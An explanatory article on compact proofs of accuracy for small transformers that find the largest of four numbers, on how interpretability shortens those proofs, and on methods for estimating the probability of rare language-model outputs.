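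Gross and colleagues trained 151 models to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. All 64⁴ possible input sequences, about 16.8 million, are equally likely. They varied only the random seed between models, training each on 384,000 random sequences. Each model has about 8,300 parameters, and the average accuracy is 99.92%.

The simplest proof is to run a model on every sequence and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ operations (140 trillion), and each extra number multiplies the count of sequences by 64. For sequences of 20 numbers, it would take 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 10²¹ times as many as OpenAI needed to train its 2020 language model GPT-3.

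### How the models find the largest number

Gross and colleagues shorten the proof with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's weights carry out its task. Their models have a single attention head, which gives each token in the sequence a score, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses these weights to average the tokens' contributions to the output.

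In the trained models, the score rises by about 1.24 when the number increases by one, which multiplies the weight by about 3.4. If a sequence contains 40 and 37, the head gives 40 about 41 times as much weight as 37. The head then copies what it attends to, in that each number contributes most to the output for that same number, except for numbers below about 7. The order of the tokens and the direct path from the last token to the output have little effect.

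### Grouping the sequences

This structure means that a proof only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For example, in the sequence 40, 12, 25, 7, each token pushes the output towards 40 or towards a given wrong answer, in proportion to the token's weight. The model ranks 40 above the wrong answer if the total push is towards 40. If we ignore the small effect of order, the total for this sequence is the average of the totals for 40, 12, 12, 7 and 40, 25, 25, 7, so if the model is right on both of those, it is also right on the original. The last token has to stay the same because it affects the weights of all the tokens.

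The program checks each combination under the worst order of tokens, then counts the sequences that the checks cover. Suppose the largest number is 40, the last is 7, and the other two are below 40. If 38 of the 40 possible third numbers pass, the model is right for every pair drawn from those 38. The program then counts 3 × 38² = 4,332 of the 3 × 40² = 4,800 such sequences as correct. It counts the rest as wrong, although the model may get many of them right.

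The program checks about 179,000 combinations instead of 16.8 million sequences, and it computes the matrix products once and reuses them. The proof takes about 2²⁵ operations (34 million) and establishes an average accuracy of 95.31%. Gross and colleagues call it the cubic proof because the number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

### Setting the unexplained parts to their worst values

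Proofs even shorter than these cannot consider every combination of three numbers, so they set some parts of the model to worst-case values. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. Interval arithmetic does the same when it combines the extreme values of two neurons that never reach those extremes together.

The account of the mechanism shows where the proof can make such pessimistic assumptions and still work. When the head attends only to the largest number, the right answer typically leads by at least 7. A smaller number can favour a wrong answer by about 43 times the ratio of its attention weight to the largest number's. This is 13 for a number one step below the largest, which could overturn the lead, but only 1.1 at three steps below and 0.3 at four. The program can therefore treat all numbers more than a few steps below the largest as if they were the most harmful one. It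 counts a sequence as wrong if another number is too close to the largest. This excludes about 6.9% of sequences in the model examined most closely.

Bounding two terms separately causes the same kind of loss if they share a variable. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the variable's average effect from one term to the other before bounding them. This raised the average proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with hardly any extra computation.

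They tried 102 proof strategies: the brute-force proof, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the shorter proofs. The table shows the averages for six of these strategies over the 151 models.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic proof | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Small numbers treated together | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without moving averages between terms | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
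| Approximate attention scores, tighter error bound | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Approximate attention scores, cheapest error bound | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The approximations in the last two rows save nothing at this size. They would only pay off with a larger vocabulary.

Gross and colleagues also trained 604 models on longer sequences or a larger vocabulary. With numbers from 0 to 63, the cubic proof gave average lower bounds on accuracy of 94.1% for five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty, in under two minutes. The models' average accuracy, estimated by sampling, was at least 99.5% in each case, so the bounds get looser as the sequences get longer.

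If only the accuracy figure matters, sampling is better than a proof. If a model gets 99.5% of 10,000 random sequences right, Hoeffding's inequality shows with 99.9% confidence that its accuracy over all sequences is at least 97.6%. But Gross and colleagues are at least as interested in using proofs to measure how well people understand a model as in the accuracy figure.

### Better explanations and tighter bounds

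Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds, but among proofs of the same kind, the bound also depended on how faithful the explanation was to the model. Several proofs assume that an attention score depends almost entirely on the size of the number being scored. Splitting the matrix of scores into simple parts, ordered by size, tests this assumption. On average, the largest part was 620 times the size of the second largest. Models with a higher ratio had tighter bounds, and for one group of proofs the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound between models.

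Gross and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. The link is partly built in, because a smaller second part leaves less error for the proof to bound. For the longer sequences and the larger vocabulary, the ratio accounted for between 22% and 42% of the variation.

This kind of measure is useful when explanations conflict. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research teams that proposed incompatible explanations of how networks carry out the same algebraic task. It presents compact proofs as a promising way to judge explanations, because they favor explanations that are both accurate and brief. In a 2025 follow-up on that task, a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

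### How small errors add up to a useless bound

The attention scores come from a product of four matrices. Multiplying them out in full is expensive for a large vocabulary, so the shortest proofs keep only the leading parts of each matrix and bound the effect of the remainders. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the remainders look like random noise, and their product changes the difference between two scores by at most 1.85. On the same scale, one step up in the number is worth about 7, so the true error is harmless. But a proof that avoids the full multiplication has to use a looser bound:

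| Way of bounding the error | Largest possible change |
|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 (exact) |
| Multiply them into two groups, then bound the product of the groups | 7.94 |
| Multiply the most that each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 |
| Pass a bound through the matrices one at a time | 97 |
| Multiply the matrices' Frobenius norms (the root of the sum of squared entries) | 2,732 |

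An error of 97 equals about 14 steps, so the proof has to allow for the head favouring a number far below the largest. This error bound takes the least compute of those in the earlier table, and the accuracy proved with it is only 31.6%. An error of 2,732 exceeds the full range of scores, about 440, and would make the proof useless. One variant, which used a similarly crude bound for the direct path, proved an accuracy of 0.0003%. That is about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences, probably ones that repeat a single number.

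When Gross and colleagues filled the four matrices with random numbers of similar size, the largest change was about 1.3. The real errors therefore mostly cancel, much as random ones would, but a worst-case proof cannot rely on this. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up across a network's layers.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) extends the approach to a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. Gross and colleagues had to write their proofs by hand for one task. The new method starts from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network trained to describe a model's activations at many layers with one short list of active features. If the description is off by ε at one layer, it is off by at most Kε + e at the next, where K bounds how much the layer can magnify a difference and e is the error the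 layer adds. With K = 2 and e = 0.1, the bound on an error that starts at zero grows to about 102 after ten layers.

The resulting bounds are informative for some individual layers but not for the whole model. Part of the new error arises when several features act on the same neuron. A training penalty raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoder still reproduced the activations almost as well. But the method has an explicit formula for this error only in layers of ordinary neurons, not in attention or normalisation layers. The method is also designed to prove a low loss on the training data, so even a tight bound would not apply to untested sequences.

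### The distance to practical language models

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 21 million times as many as the models that find the largest of four numbers. Brute force is infeasible for any practical language model, since a vocabulary of 48,000 tokens allows more than 10¹⁵⁴ sequences of 33 tokens. For the same vocabulary and length, the cubic proof would take about 10¹⁸ operations, which a modern graphics processor could finish in hours.

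The proof only works for a single attention layer on a task whose right answer is known for every input. Practical language models have many layers and include components that the small models lack, and nobody can explain how they work in comparable detail. Even for the small models, Gross and colleagues left the effect of rounding errors to future work.

The uniform distribution is another problem. It suits the task of finding the largest number, but almost every random sequence of words is gibberish, so a language model could be right on 99% of random sequences and wrong on all real text. Gross and colleagues point out that their program bounds the accuracy on each group of sequences separately, so a user can reweight the groups for another distribution, though they warn that the bound may be poor if that distribution is very different. Without reweighting, the cubic proof leaves 4.69%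 of sequences unproved, so it gives no guarantee for a distribution that makes some sequences more than 21 times as likely as the uniform one does. Real text is concentrated on a tiny share of all sequences, so its ratio would be many orders of magnitude higher.

### Estimating rare outputs without a proof

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behavior. Wu and Hilton (2024) take this approach in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, work done at the Alignment Research Center, which also funded the work on compact proofs. They propose choosing an input distribution broad enough to give some probability to any input the model might receive in use. A failure on real inputs could then be extremely rare under that distribution, so the method has to estimate tiny probabilities.

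They tested transformers with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The inputs came from eight distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, and the task was to estimate how often the model would rank a given token as the most likely to come next. Wu and Hilton chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they measured by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to see most of these events even once. They compared two approaches:

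- **Importance sampling** draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common, then weights each result to correct for the change. One version changes the probability of each token separately, and the other changes whole sequences step by step.
- **Activation extrapolation** fits a distribution to the model's internal values and reads the probability off its tail. The better version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits each internal vector into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns n samples into n² artificial ones, but it assumes that the two parts are independent.

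Both versions of importance sampling beat QLD, and QLD beat a simple bell curve, which was barely better than a constant guess. Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event. If a model computed a cryptographic hash, finding an input for a given output would be practically impossible, but the output's probability would be easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

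The comparison has weaknesses. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the reference values for the rarest tokens are rough. Wu and Hilton also adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities of other tokens, which a user would not have. The tokens in each input are independent, so even the "English" inputs are incoherent.

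*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) avoids that adjustment by using a scoring rule that still works when a method returns zero, as importance sampling often does for the rarest tokens. The paper also introduces a method that applies multi-level splitting, which Li, Zhao and colleagues used for handwritten characters, to the model's internal values. When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the score penalised underestimates much more heavily, QLD could score best because it tends to overestimate. The new method's accuracy depends on a fitted distribution of internal values, which may be wrong in the tails.

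Another method, from *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), estimates how often a language model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt when it chooses its words at random. It generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to turn harmful. It then copies answers in groups that have few and drops some from groups that have many, adjusting the answers' weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is correct on average however the answers are grouped, and the method also works on large modern models. A single run can still miss rare sequences of words that lead to a harmful answer and return an estimate that is far too low.
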